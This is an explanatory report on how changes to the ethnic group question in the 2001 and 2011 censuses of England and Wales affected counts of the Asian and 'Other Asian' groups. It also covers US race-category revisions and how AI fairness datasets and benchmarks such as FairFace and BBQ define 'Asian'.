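Some of the recorded changes also come from the length of the list, because the same people giving the same answers will seem less consistent if the office sorts them into more groups. The 1991 form had a single White box, so nobody could be recorded as moving from one White group to another. Between 2001 and 2011, such moves made up about 5,900 of the 16,891 changes in the matrix. Excluding them lowers the proportion who changed to 2.6%.

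#### The Chinese group

The move had little effect on who was recorded as Chinese. ONS had tested this beforehand on eight linked records. The later study had 1,524 Chinese people, of whom 1,386 were recorded as Chinese again at the next census. The group's stability, meaning the percentage of people in a group at one census who are in the same group at the next, was therefore 91%, the same as in the decade before. About as many people joined the group as left it, so its size changed by only 0.1%.

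After Simpson and colleagues excluded answers that the census office had filled in, 99% of people born in China or Hong Kong stayed in the Chinese group, compared with 90% of those born in the UK. Most minority groups showed a similar pattern by birthplace, so the difference does not suggest a particular problem with the new heading. The position of the word "Chinese" on the page seems to have mattered little to people looking for it.

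#### Who moved into "Other Asian"

The change had a much larger effect on people whose ethnic group had no tick box of its own. Of the 1,397 people recorded under "any other" ethnic group in 2001, 784 were in "Other Asian" ten years later and only 173 were still in "any other". The table shows the main flows into and out of "Other Asian", excluding the 1,007 people who were in it both times.

| Group at the other census | Moved into "Other Asian" | Moved out of "Other Asian" | Net gain |
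|---|---|---|---|
| Any other ethnic group | 784 | 143 | 641 |
| Indian | 540 | 342 | 198 |
| Pakistani | 243 | 193 | 50 |
| Arab (new in 2011) | None | 119 | −119 |
| All remaining groups | 421 | 212 | 209 |

This switching alone increased "Other Asian" by 48% among people who had been in the country all along. About two-thirds of the net gain came from "any other". Many people also moved between "Other Asian" and the Indian and Pakistani groups, but the moves in each direction mostly cancelled out. They did not affect the Asian total because all three groups are counted as Asian.

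Gardener and Connolly's profile of the 2001 "any other" group strongly suggests who the 784 were. Over half of the group (53%) had been born in the Far East, including 15% in the Philippines and 15% in Japan. The 2001 "Other Asian" group was quite different. Its largest overseas birthplace was Sri Lanka (24%), and another 16% of its members came from the Middle East. By 2011 the typical member of "Other Asian" had changed, although the label was almost the same, because some Arab people had moved to their own tick box and many Filipino and Japanese people had joined the group.

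Such a swap can change a social statistic even if nobody's circumstances change. Gardener and Connolly report that 10% of "Other Asian" men and women were unemployed in 2001, compared with 8% of people in "any other" who had been born in the Far East. Combining the two groups would lower the "Other Asian" rate. Simpson and colleagues therefore warn that changes over time in the social and economic profile of these residual groups have little meaning.

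#### Did people move, or did the office move them?

The profile also suggests that ONS moved some 2001 write-ins from the heading where people had written them. If the roughly 22,000 Filipinos who wrote under the Asian heading had been left there, they would have formed about 9% of "Other Asian", a larger share than people born in Iran. But Gardener and Connolly do not list the Philippines among the group's ten main countries of birth.

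Those Filipinos seem to have been counted in "any other". Of the people in that group who described themselves, 23% were Filipino and 21% Japanese, or roughly 37,000 and 34,000 people. Both figures are close to the number who gave that answer anywhere on the form, and well above the number who gave it under "Chinese or other". ONS therefore appears to have put East Asian write-ins in "any other", whichever heading people had chosen. The shared code list, which places Filipino and Japanese near Chinese, is consistent with this.

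If that is right, some of the 784 may have written the same word under the same heading in both censuses and changed group only because ONS changed its rule. Simpson and colleagues treat the movement as a response to the new layout, in which the Chinese box encouraged others from eastern Asia to write their answers nearby. Both explanations probably hold for some people. The linked records show only the group in which ONS finally placed each person, so they cannot be used to separate the two.

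#### What switching did to the Asian total

The linked sample contains the same people at both dates, so births, deaths and migration cannot affect its totals. Even so, the number under the Asian heading rose 10%, from 21,509 to 23,703. The Chinese box accounts for 1,524 of the additional 2,194 people. The other 670 are the net gain from people who were recorded differently the second time.

Adding Chinese residents to the 2001 Asian total corrects about 70% of the artificial increase in this sample. Correcting the rest requires linked records for individuals, which the published tables do not contain.

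Some people also left the Asian heading. Besides the 119 who moved from "Other Asian" to Arab, 386 people recorded as Indian in 2001 were under "any other" in 2011. The paper does not explain this, but some may have been Sikhs who preferred to write in "Sikh". In 2021, 77,000 people did so under "Other" and 23,000 under the Asian heading, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Ethnic group, England and Wales* (2022). The figure of 670 is net of such losses.

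### Why people's recorded group changed

Simpson and colleagues estimate how much each of seven reasons contributed to the changes between 2001 and 2011.

| Reason | Share of all changes |
|---|---|
| The question changed | 10–15% |
| The office filled in a missing answer | 19% |
| Processing errors | 2.6% |
| The office assigned a write-in differently | About 0.5% |
| A different person filled in the form | 10–15% |
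| The person's identity changed | 5–10% |
| More than one answer fitted | 38–53% |

The range for the changed question is based on two direct counts, plus an allowance for smaller alterations that could not be isolated. Moves into the new Arab and Gypsy or Irish Traveller boxes made up just under 5% of all changes, and the 784 moves from "any other" to "Other Asian" made up another 4.6%. The question had mattered far more between 1991 and 2001, when moves into the new Mixed groups made up 39% of all changes.

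The spacing of boxes can also affect the figures. In 2001 the British and Irish boxes shared a line, and some people who meant to tick "British" may have ticked the box between the two labels, which counted as Irish. Of the 1,008 people recorded as Irish in 2001 and British in 2011, slightly more than half had been born outside Ireland and Northern Ireland and described their national identity only as British, English, Scottish or Welsh. The Indian and Pakistani boxes also shared a line, but only 69 people moved from Indian to Pakistani and 86 the other way, so the layout seems to have caused few errors there.

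#### Answers supplied by someone else

When a respondent left the question blank, ONS used a program to copy the answer from a similar household nearby. It did this for 1.6 million records in 2011, about 3% of the total. The method works well for large groups but poorly for small ones, because they have fewer similar households to copy from. Among people who left the question blank in 2011, 97% of those who had answered "White British" in 2001 were assigned the same group again, compared with only 54% of those who had answered "Indian".

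Relatives also answer for one another, and a parent may not choose the box that a grown-up child would. The fifth row accounts for this, but the evidence for its size is indirect. In a survey that repeated the census questions a few months later, someone else had answered the census for 8% of adults whose answer changed, compared with 5% of all adults. The authors raised their estimate above 8% because the survey figure excludes children.

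The fourth row reflects how ONS coded write-in answers. About 25,000 people wrote in "Kashmiri" at each census. ONS counted them as Pakistani in 2001 but left them in the residual "Other" groups in 2011. Simpson and colleagues estimate that this affected only 80 people in the linked sample, but the effect on the Pakistani group was not trivial. The group's published count rose by 57% over the decade, from 714,826 to 1,124,511. Taking the Kashmiri answers out of the 2001 figure raises the growth to 63%. A coding rule that respondents never saw therefore changed the growth figure by about six percentage points, even for a group that looks like one of the safest to compare across censuses.

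Simpson and Akinwale report that coding mistakes in 2001 put significant numbers of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi people into "Other Asian". Some of the later movement from "Other Asian" to those three groups may therefore have come from ONS coding people correctly in 2011.

#### Changes of identity and ambiguous answers

To separate lasting changes of identity from other reasons for changed answers, Simpson and colleagues compared answers given ten years apart with answers given a few months apart. If identities shift gradually, the longer gap should produce many more changes. But 96.0% of people gave the same answer in the linked censuses, compared with 94.7% in a follow-up survey two to five months after the 2011 census. Leaving out census answers given on someone else's behalf, and including children, raised the follow-up figure only to 95.7%.

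The Labour Force Survey, a large official household survey, gave a similar result. The same people answered the 2001 question in 2010 and the 2011 question in early 2011. Across nine groups, 97.5% gave matching answers, compared with 97.8% over ten years in the census.

In both comparisons, the two answers were collected in different ways. The follow-up survey used face-to-face interviews, and interviewers drew out many more Mixed answers than the census form had. The Labour Force Survey switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews between the two questions. Such differences would produce extra mismatches over a short period and could hide a real build-up of changed identities over a long one. The authors acknowledge this and conclude that lasting changes cannot have been more common than mismatches due to the method, so their 5–10% figure is a reasoned guess.

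An earlier comparison, for the decade to 2001, gave a less extreme result. About half of the instability between censuses also appeared when interviewers repeated the question within six weeks, according to Simpson's research briefing for the Centre on Dynamics of Ethnicity, *How have people’s ethnic identities changed in England and Wales?* (2014).

The last row of the table covers people who could accurately tick more than one box. Someone with family origins in Britain and India, for example, might choose Mixed White and Asian, other Mixed, Other Asian, Indian or any other group. They can tick a different box each time even if their sense of identity is settled. Their choice between equally reasonable answers determines whether the census counts them as Asian, and a change to the headings may be enough to alter that choice.

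This last share, 38–53%, is also the least secure number in the table, because it is what remains after subtracting all the others from 100%. One of those others, the entry for processing errors, looks doubtful. It is the sum of the ONS error rates for 2001 (1.4%) and 2011 (1.2%), which seem to be percentages of all answers, but the table presents it as a percentage of changes. Since only 4.0% of people changed group, errors in 2.6% of all answers could in principle account for most of the changes. That is hard to reconcile with the other rows, so the two rates may measure something narrower than they appear to. Either way, the finding that many people fit several boxes rests more on the short-term surveys than on the subtraction.

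### How much of the growth came from births and migration

The Asian population did grow between 2001 and 2011, and the published total rose by 1.94 million. Moving the 2001 Chinese population into the total accounts for 227,000 of that rise, or 12%. If each person in the linked sample represents about a hundred people, changes in people's recorded group added roughly 67,000 more, or 3%. Births, deaths and migration would then account for the remaining 85%.

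This agrees with the researchers' own assessment. *The stability of ethnic group and religion in the Censuses* (Simpson, Jivraj and Warren, 2014), an early summary of their work, attributes the great majority of change in the size of ethnic groups to births, deaths and migration, in proportions that varied by group. *Why has ethnic diversity grown?* reports that the Pakistani and Bangladeshi populations grew mostly because births outnumbered deaths. This was because minority groups had many young adults and few old people, not because their families were unusually large.

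The growth of the "Other Asian" group is the hardest to divide up in this way. The Centre on Dynamics of Ethnicity cautions that even the group's 48% gain from switching was small compared with its overall growth, since its population more than trebled. But only people who answered both censuses can switch. The linked records cover between 35% and 60% of the 2011 population of most minority groups and omit recent arrivals.

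A Filipino nurse who came to England in 2005, for example, never saw the 2001 form, so she cannot appear as someone who switched categories. She is correctly counted in the 2011 "Other Asian" total as growth through migration, but under the 2001 rules she would probably have been counted under "any other" and not in the Asian total. The estimate of 67,000 is therefore likely to understate how much the new form and the new coding added to the Asian heading.

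One way to avoid the difficulty is to combine the groups on both sides of the blurred boundary. "Other Asian" and "any other" together had 461,000 people in 2001. With the new Arab box included, they had 1.4 million in 2011, about three times as many. The combined population therefore grew very fast, wherever the boundary is drawn. The census tables cannot be used to work out how many of the additional people would have counted as Asian on the old form.

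## How statisticians keep ethnic group figures comparable

When the ethnic group question changes between censuses, as it did between 2001 and 2011, statisticians can warn users about the break, restrict comparisons to groups that the change barely affected, or find out how the same people answer both questions and adjust the figures. They can also try to limit future breaks when they decide which tick boxes to add and which question official surveys should use.

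### Warning users and dropping to detail

When the Office for National Statistics published the 2011 results, it told readers not to compare the "Asian" total or the "Asian other" group with the 2001 figures, and to use the detailed groups instead. It expected the Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese counts to remain comparable.

Whether a heading's total stays comparable after a revision depends on whether the changes stay within that heading. The 2011 form also had a new box for Gypsies and Irish Travellers and a longer label for the White British box. Both changes were within the White heading, so ONS still considered the White total comparable, according to the UK Statistics Authority paper on the 2011 question. The Chinese box moved from one heading to another, which changed both headings' totals but left the Chinese count usable.

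Comparing detailed ethnic groups works only if both sets of tables include them. Someone who has only a broad Asian total for 2001 can't work out what it would have been with Chinese residents included. A sample survey may have too few Bangladeshi or Chinese respondents in one town to give a figure for each. For small numbers of written-in answers, the Government Statistical Service suggests that offices suppress the figure or merge it into the relevant "other" group.

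ONS also advised against ever presenting a combined Asian category, but in the same article it reported that the share of people in its Annual Population Survey who were "Asian or Asian British" rose from 4.9% in 2005 to 6.1% in 2010. This comparison is probably sound, because ONS was still using the 2001 question in its household surveys in 2010. Combined figures are hard to compare when the category's definition changes between the two dates, so a blanket rule against them is stricter than comparability requires.

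### Comparing only the stable groups

Simpson and colleagues recommend comparing seven groups across the three censuses from 1991 to 2011, and twelve across the last two.

| Heading in 2011 | Comparable, 1991–2011 | Comparable, 2001–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| White | White, as one group | White British, White Irish, Other White |
| Mixed | None | White and Black Caribbean, White and Black African, White and Asian |
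| Asian | Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi, Chinese | Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi, Chinese |
| Black | Caribbean, African | Caribbean, African |
| Other | None | None |

To make the list of twelve, a group had to keep more than half its members, measured both forward from 2001 and back from 2011. "Other Asian" narrowly missed the forward threshold, at 49.7%. It fell well short of the backward one, since only a third of its 2011 members who had also answered the 2001 census had been in the group then.

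The residual "other" groups can't be reliably compared over time because so many people move in and out of them that a change in, for example, their unemployment rate may mean little. Simpson and colleagues advise leaving these groups out of comparisons over time, or merging them with the new Arab group into a single remainder so that the groups still add up to the whole population. They want any such remainder to be clearly marked with a warning.

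The 50% threshold is a judgement, and a generous one, since the White and Black African group passed even though 43% of its 2001 members were in a different group ten years later. The test also covers only people who answered both censuses, and fewer than a third of the Black African and Other White residents of 2011 had a linked record from 2001. For those groups, a pass shows that long-settled residents use the label fairly consistently, but little about the newcomers who make up most of the group.

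Restricting the comparison also leaves out the "Other Asian" group, which includes the people most affected by the 2011 change. The group made up a fifth of everyone under the Asian heading that year, and included most of the Filipino and Japanese residents whose inconsistent answers had led ONS to move the Chinese box.

### Why not compare the broad headings?

Merging ethnic groups under a broader heading can make figures steadier, since a move from Indian to "Other Asian" doesn't matter if both count as Asian. Simpson and colleagues found that a little under half of all changes of group between 2001 and 2011 took place within a heading. The Asian heading kept 94.3% of its members, compared with 88.0% for the Indian group and 91.9% for the Pakistani group. But the Bangladeshi group, at 96.5%, was more stable than the Asian heading.

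They concluded that the gain was too small to justify losing the detail the question is meant to collect. Simpson and Akinwale had reached a similar view about the previous decade after trying to merge the new Mixed groups with single groups and finding no combination that gave reliable comparisons.

ONS preferred detail for a different reason, and the stability figures are not relevant to it. Stability depends only on whether a group's original members stay, so it does not fall when a whole tick-box category is added. A heading can therefore keep nearly all its members and still be useless for measuring growth. If ONS had placed every White respondent under the Asian heading in 2011, for example, the heading's stability would have risen, because people who had moved from an Asian group to a White one would have counted as staying.

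A user with detailed counts can also add them up under either the 2001 or the 2011 definition, which is impossible with only a published total. This matters most to the local authorities that told ONS they needed to compare headings. They can compare broad figures fairly if they add up the same detailed groups in both years.

### Asking the same people both questions

Double coding means classifying the same people under both the old and the new definition. Official surveys offer a chance to do this after each census. *50 years of collecting ethnicity data* describes how the Labour Force Survey has adopted new versions of the census ethnicity question since 1992. The survey interviews the same people several times over a year, so some could answer both the old and the new version.

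The comparison of early 2011, when interviewers put the 2011 question to people who had answered the 2001 version the year before, was an exercise of this kind. It left out children under 16 and, as far as possible, answers given on someone else's behalf. Simpson and colleagues give the share of each group who stayed in it:

| Group under the 2001 question | Same group under the 2011 question |
|---|---|
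| Pakistani | 96.2% |
| Bangladeshi | 92.1% |
| Indian | 90.5% |
| Chinese | 85.1% |
| Other Asian | 59.9% |
| Other | 35.3% |

The lower survey figure for Chinese people more likely reflects the switch from face-to-face to telephone interviews, or chance in a small group, than the new heading. The same change was made to the census form, and 91% of Chinese people stayed in the group there over ten years.

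A control group would have helped to settle this. If telephone interviewers had repeated the 2001 question to half the sample and asked the other half the 2011 question, any difference between the halves would have been due to the question. Instead, everyone got the new question and the new mode of interview together. The percentages also show only how many people left a group. To correct a total, a statistician needs the full cross-table, which also shows which groups those people moved to.

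Write-in answers are easier to double code than ticked boxes. An office that keeps people's original words can sort them under both rules without contacting anyone. For example, it could count every "Kashmiri" as Pakistani under the 2001 rule, then as "other" under the 2011 rule. Ticks can't be reinterpreted this way, because a tick for "Indian" doesn't show how the person would have answered with a different list of options.

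### Bridging two classifications

Bridging uses results from a double-coded sample to convert totals for the whole population from one set of categories to another. US statisticians needed it after the federal race categories changed in 1997. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets these categories for all federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) gives their history. The first version, from 1977, had four racial groups, one of them "Asian or Pacific Islander". People of mixed background went into whichever group best matched how their community saw them. The 1997 version made self-identification the preferred method, separated Asian from Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, and let people choose more than one race.

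If a group has been split in two, a statistician can easily add the parts back together. Multiple answers are harder to convert, because the 1977 list has no equivalent category for a person who ticks both "Asian" and "White". This caused a problem for the National Center for Health Statistics, which calculates death rates by dividing deaths by population. The 2000 census counted the population under the new categories, but many states were still recording deaths under the old ones.

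The Center's own health interview survey provided the link. Interviewers let people name several races, then asked which one described them best. The proportions who chose each race gave the bridge:

$$B_j = N_j + \sum_c p_{cj} N_c$$

Here *B<sub>j</sub>* is the estimated total for old group *j*, and *N<sub>j</sub>* is the number of people who chose only that group. *N<sub>c</sub>* is the number who chose a combination *c*, such as Asian and White, and *p<sub>cj</sub>* is the share of them who would pick *j* if they had to pick one.

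Suppose 9,000 people in a county choose only an Asian or Pacific Islander group, 50,000 choose only White, and 1,000 choose both. If 40% of the people in the survey who choose both name Asian as their best single answer, the bridged totals are 9,400 Asian or Pacific Islander and 50,600 White. If the true share were 60%, the Asian or Pacific Islander total would be 9,600, a difference of about 2%. The error grows with the number of people who give several answers. The share may also vary with age and place, so the Center used a statistical model that accounted for both instead of one national figure.

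Linked census records also allow a rough bridge for the British change. In 2001, 219,754 people in England and Wales were in the "any other" ethnic group. The table scales up the moves between categories made by the 1,397 members of that group in Simpson and colleagues' sample to the whole group.

| Group in 2011 | People in the sample | Share | Estimate for the 2001 population |
|---|---|---|---|
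| Other Asian | 784 | 56% | 123,000 |
| Indian, Pakistani or Chinese | 89 | 6% | 14,000 |
| Any other ethnic group | 173 | 12% | 27,000 |
| Arab | 158 | 11% | 25,000 |
| White or Mixed groups | 193 | 14% | 30,000 |

On this estimate, about 137,000 people outside the Asian heading in 2001, besides those in the Chinese group, would have been under it with the 2011 arrangements. A full bridge would repeat the calculation for every group and subtract the people who moved the other way. It would still be weaker than the American bridge, because the two answers are ten years apart and the sample leaves out anyone who died or emigrated in between. Any bridge is useful for totals and rates, but it cannot identify which group an individual belongs in, so it cannot be used to correct a person's record.

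### The unfinished American revision

OMB revised the standards again in March 2024. The new version merges the separate race and Hispanic-origin questions into one, adds a "Middle Eastern or North African" category and makes collecting data on detailed groups the default. OMB (2024) describes the categories as "sociopolitical constructs" and does not claim that they define race biologically or genetically. Officials from across the federal government reviewed the research and public comments before OMB decided. The Census Bureau had begun exploring a combined question in 2008.

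The revision has been delayed and might not be used. OMB (2025) announced in September that the new standards "continue to be in effect" but gave agencies more time. The deadline for updating data collections moved from March to September 2029, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. That December, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that the Trump administration was considering not using the changes. OMB (2026) then extended the deadline for agencies to submit their plans by a year, to March 2027.

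In May 2026 the Census Bureau went back to the 1997 categories for the 2027 round of its large annual American Community Survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). The 2024 standards are still officially in force, but one of the main surveys they were written for won't use them in 2027.

The next US census may not ask about race. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a proposed rule published in September, argues that a count used to divide seats in Congress among the states should be "colorblind". *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the Bureau would drop race and ethnicity from the 2030 form but could still ask about them in other surveys and take data from government records. Comments closed on 2 November. An outside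 analysis of 52,424 of them found 86% opposed to the proposal, although commenters are not a representative sample.

The Bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts without asking people, or whether records would replace people's own answers. If they did, the categories could keep their names while the way people are assigned to them changed. Even smaller changes in method can have large effects. The share of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, and the Bureau attributes a substantial part of the rise to better question design, coding and processing.

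### How a new box gets onto the British form

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses a published scoring system to decide which new ethnic group boxes to add to the census. It received requests for 55 new boxes for the 2021 census. According to its evaluation, staff first scored each request from 0 to 2 on two kinds of need: monitoring equality and developing policy, and planning services or allocating money. Only eight requests scored above zero on either.

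Staff then scored those eight on whether other census answers could supply the information, whether people without a box would be confused about where to answer, and whether a new box would affect comparisons with 2011. For comparability, a box with no effect scored 2, one whose effect ONS could reliably estimate scored 1, and one that would cause a major break scored 0. Four requests reached the last stage, where researchers tested whether the box was clear and acceptable to the public and to the group itself.

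| Requested box | Weighted score | Expected effect on comparisons with 2011 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roma | 16.5 | Some, probably small | New box |
| Somali | 13.5 | Small for the broad headings | Write-in space under African |
| Sikh | 12 | Asian, Other and Indian figures could change | No box |
| Jewish | 9.5 | White and Other figures could change | No box |
| Kashmiri | 9.5 | None for the broad headings | No box |
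| Korean | 8.5 | Only "Other Asian", by a known amount | No box |
| Gypsy and Irish Traveller, separately | 8 each | None, because users can add the two | No box |

Comparability had limited influence on which proposed tick boxes reached the last stage. The Korean and Kashmiri boxes would have had almost no effect on the Asian total, because 97% of people who wrote in "Korean" in 2011 and 98% of those who wrote in "Kashmiri" were already under the Asian heading. Neither reached the last stage, but the Sikh box did, even though it posed the greatest risk to the Asian figures. 51% of Sikh write-ins were under "Other" and 48% under Asian. Of the 423,158 people who gave their religion as Sikh, 74% had ticked "Indian", and these roughly 313,000 people made up more than a fifth of the Indian group.

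The Sikh box failed at the last stage for other reasons. In an online test that offered the box, most Sikhs still ticked "Indian". Opinion on the box was also divided. A survey of gurdwaras, the Sikh places of worship, found strong support for it, but some people in focus groups disliked having to choose between "Sikh" and "Indian", and others were suspicious of a box that separated Sikhs from other Asians.

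Jewish and Kashmiri both scored 9.5, but only Jewish went forward. ONS held back Kashmiri partly because, in its 2009 research, people were unsure which box to tick when one was labelled "Kashmiri". The procedure deals with requests for new boxes, so it does not prevent a change like the one in 2011, when ONS moved an existing box.

### One question for official surveys

Two surveys taken in the same year may define an ethnic group differently, and the government's harmonised standard is meant to address this. Officials developed it between 2008 and 2010 alongside the 2011 census questions. The Government Statistical Service considers surveys that use the standard broadly comparable with each other and with the 2011 census, and advises against comparing them with surveys that use another measure. It also prefers detailed groups to the five broad ones.

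Each UK nation has its own version of the standard ethnic group question, so UK-wide figures lose some detail. Scotland has a single write-in for mixed backgrounds where England has several boxes, so statisticians can give only one Mixed total for Great Britain. Figures for the Asian groups keep more detail because Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese appear in all four versions. Northern Ireland's version also has an Asian heading, which its 2021 census form lacked.

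A person's recorded ethnic group can differ between two sources even when both use the same list of groups. ONS linked the 2011 census records of 6.7 million schoolchildren in England to their school records from the same year and sorted both into the same 17 groups. Simpson and colleagues report that 13% of the children were in different groups in the two sources. For the Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese groups, between 83% and 92% matched.

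Statisticians have been reviewing the standard since March 2022, after an independent taskforce on inclusive data called for an update. Until they finish, they advise existing surveys to keep the 2011-based question, while new surveys that can't wait should use the questions from the 2021 and 2022 censuses. In England and Wales, both versions put Chinese under the Asian heading, but only the newer one has a Roma box.

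The new standard will probably let people choose several answers, which would give British statisticians the problem their American counterparts faced after 1997. In 2001, about 2% of respondents in England and Wales ticked more than one ethnic group even though the form told them to tick one, and ONS assigned each of them to a single group. To build a good bridge between the old and new figures, ONS would need to ask the same people both questions before surveys stop using the old one.

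## How AI evaluations choose their ethnic and racial groups

British officials consult the public and run trials before they add a box to the census form. People who test AI systems rarely have the time or money for that, and they usually start from groups that someone else has defined. A label such as "Asian" can enter a test in five ways, and one test may combine several.

| Route | Who chooses the groups | Who places a person in one | Does the person have a say? |
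|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from a census | The census office | Usually the person | Yes, within the list |
| Inherited from a dataset | Whoever built the dataset | Whoever labelled it | Only if the builder asked |
| Judged from a face | The dataset's builder | Paid annotators | No |
| Inferred from a name | The tester | The tester, from statistics on names | No |
| Fixed by law | Legislators or regulators | Usually the person, on a form | Yes, within the list |

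### Borrowing from the census

Few researchers seem to copy the census categories, although doing so would give them a published list with matching population figures. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers from the first three years of FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness, and found that none used the exact categories of the US census.

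Some testers adapt a census list. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) aimed to build a collection of face photographs that was more racially balanced than earlier ones, most of which consisted largely of White faces. They began with the US Census Bureau's groups: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. The US government regarded Latino as an ethnicity, but Kärkkäinen and Joo treated it as a race because they thought people could judge it from a face. They made separate groups for Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people, who in their view "look clearly distinct". They then dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found very few pictures of either.

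That left seven groups, none of them called simply "Asian". The changes make sense for sorting photographs, but the original list had a different purpose. A census office would not remove a group because a photo-sharing site had few pictures of its members.

### Judging a face

The FairFace collection has 108,501 photographs, mostly from the website Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge each person's race, gender and age group. Three workers judged each picture, and the researchers kept a label if at least two agreed. If all three differed, three more workers judged the picture, and the researchers discarded it if they also differed. The researchers then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the pictures where its labels differed from the workers'.

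These labels are entirely ascribed, since the people in the photographs took no part in choosing them. Discarding disputed pictures also removes the faces that onlookers find hardest to classify, so the groups look more distinct in the dataset than they would in everyday life.

Even so, the researchers' own results cast some doubt on whether the groups are "clearly distinct". They tested a FairFace-trained model on new photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests, which other workers had labelled. On average, the model agreed with the workers on 76% of East Asian faces, 61% of Indian faces and only 38% of Southeast Asian faces. When they counted East and Southeast Asian as one group, agreement was 88%, so much of the difficulty was in telling those two groups apart.

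### Inferring a group from a name

People who test language models often use names to indicate a person's ethnic or racial group, because text doesn't show faces. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions that tests whether models rely on stereotypes. In one question, an Asian man and a Black man arrive at a courthouse for a hearing, and the model is asked which of them uses drugs. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown" or an equivalent phrase. Another version adds a sentence that gives the answer.

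For questions without an answer in the text, the bias score is

$$s = (1-a)(2b-1)$$

where *a* is the share of questions the model gets right by choosing "unknown", and *b* is the share of its remaining answers that match the stereotype. Suppose a model chooses "unknown" for 60 of 100 questions and picks a person for the other 40, matching the stereotype in 30 cases. Then *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.75 and the score is 0.2, or 20%. A model that matches the stereotype exactly as often as it goes against it scores zero, however many questions it gets wrong.

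The benchmark covers nine kinds of bias, mostly taken from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's list of characteristics protected from workplace discrimination. Race and ethnicity form one category and nationality another. Half the question templates for race identify people by a group label such as "Asian", and the other half by a personal name.

Parrish and colleagues paired English given names with Asian family names because Americans often can't tell whether a given name from an Asian language belongs to a man or a woman. Indian Americans use English given names less often than Chinese Americans do, so "Jenny Singh" is a less likely name than "Jenny Wang". The researchers therefore used only family names common in East Asian countries and left out names such as Patel. They also wrote no questions in the race category aimed specifically at South Asians, so a stereotype about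 Indians could appear only under nationality.

"Asian" thus excluded South Asians for a reason unrelated to who is Asian. The choice is defensible for a test that needs names with a clear gender, and Parrish and colleagues explain it fully in an appendix. But someone who sees only a score for race and ethnicity would have no reason to suspect that South Asians were left out.

Parrish and colleagues relied heavily on US census data to choose names. At least 90% of people with each chosen Asian family name were recorded as Asian. For Black family names the minimum was only 42%, because few American surnames belong mainly to Black people. Those names therefore depend more on the given name to indicate race, as in "Jermaine Washington". There were no usable figures for Middle Eastern and Arab names, because the US census often counts people of Middle Eastern descent as White. For these, Parrish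 and colleagues used Wikipedia's lists of names and checked a sample of well-known people with each surname.

The benchmark does not define "Asian" for the model in the questions that use the word, so what it covers there depends on how people used it in the text the model learned from. One of the models that Parrish and colleagues tested gave different results for "Black" and "African American", although the two labels largely cover the same people in the United States.

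Companies that want to check their own products for bias face a similar choice when they don't know their customers' race. *Imperfect Inferences*, by Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, describes a dispute over whether companies should infer it. Some researchers and advocates want them to do so to find discrimination, while sceptics object that the inferences are inaccurate and that the categories themselves are questionable.

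### Inheriting a label

Researchers who use an existing dataset can adopt its groups instead of choosing their own. UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 face images, includes a race label in each file's name, as a number from 0 to 4. The numbers stand for White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others", which includes Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people.

Researchers may also alter the groups to fit a second dataset. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) trained a model on UTKFace to sort faces into African-American, Asian and Caucasian, the groups used in the study's main dataset. The researchers left UTKFace's "Asian" group unchanged, discarded every picture labelled Indian, and combined White with "Others", which included Latino and Middle Eastern people, to form Caucasian.

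Kärkkäinen and Joo merged East and Southeast Asian into "Asian" and kept Indian separate when they compared their dataset with UTKFace. Users can merge detailed labels this way, just as census users can add up tick-boxes, but splitting a merged label requires going back to the pictures.

Labels can stay in use longer than the systems they were first used to test. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) uses FairFace to test models that handle both images and text. The paper regroups the ages to reflect different stages of social and economic life but keeps the race labels from the 2019 annotators.

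Later work has reused BBQ in a similar way. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which set up a broad collection of tests for language models, uses the BBQ questions without further processing. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) applies them to small language models and changes BBQ's scoring of correct answers. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which describes a method for reducing bias in large models, uses only the questions on gender, nationality and religion. A recent result "on BBQ" may therefore depend on names chosen in 2021, or may not include the race questions.

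### Groups fixed by law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. The law, not the auditor, sets the groups. They are the categories large American employers already use to report on their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission: Hispanic or Latino, White, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and two or more races.

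For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 30% of Asian applicants and 40% of the group with the highest rate, the ratio for Asian applicants is 0.75. Applicants usually report their own group on a voluntary form, and the audit must include the number of people left out because their group was unknown.

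"Asian" is a broad category here, covering people with origins in the Far East, Southeast Asia or the Indian subcontinent under the 1997 federal definition set out in *Who counts as Asian* (Lee and Ramakrishnan, 2019). But the employment categories count anyone who is Hispanic as Hispanic, whatever their race, and anyone else with one Asian and one White parent can be counted under two or more races. Because New York's law refers to the federal list instead of including its own, a change to the federal categories would carry over to the city's audits.

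The table compares these instruments with the latest English census.

| Instrument | Who counts as "Asian" | Where South Asians go |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, group labels | No definition given | No race question aimed at them |
| BBQ, personal names | People with family names common in East Asia | Left out |
| FairFace, seven groups | No single group; East Asian and Southeast Asian | A separate Indian group |
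| FairFace, merged to four | East and Southeast Asian | A separate Indian group |
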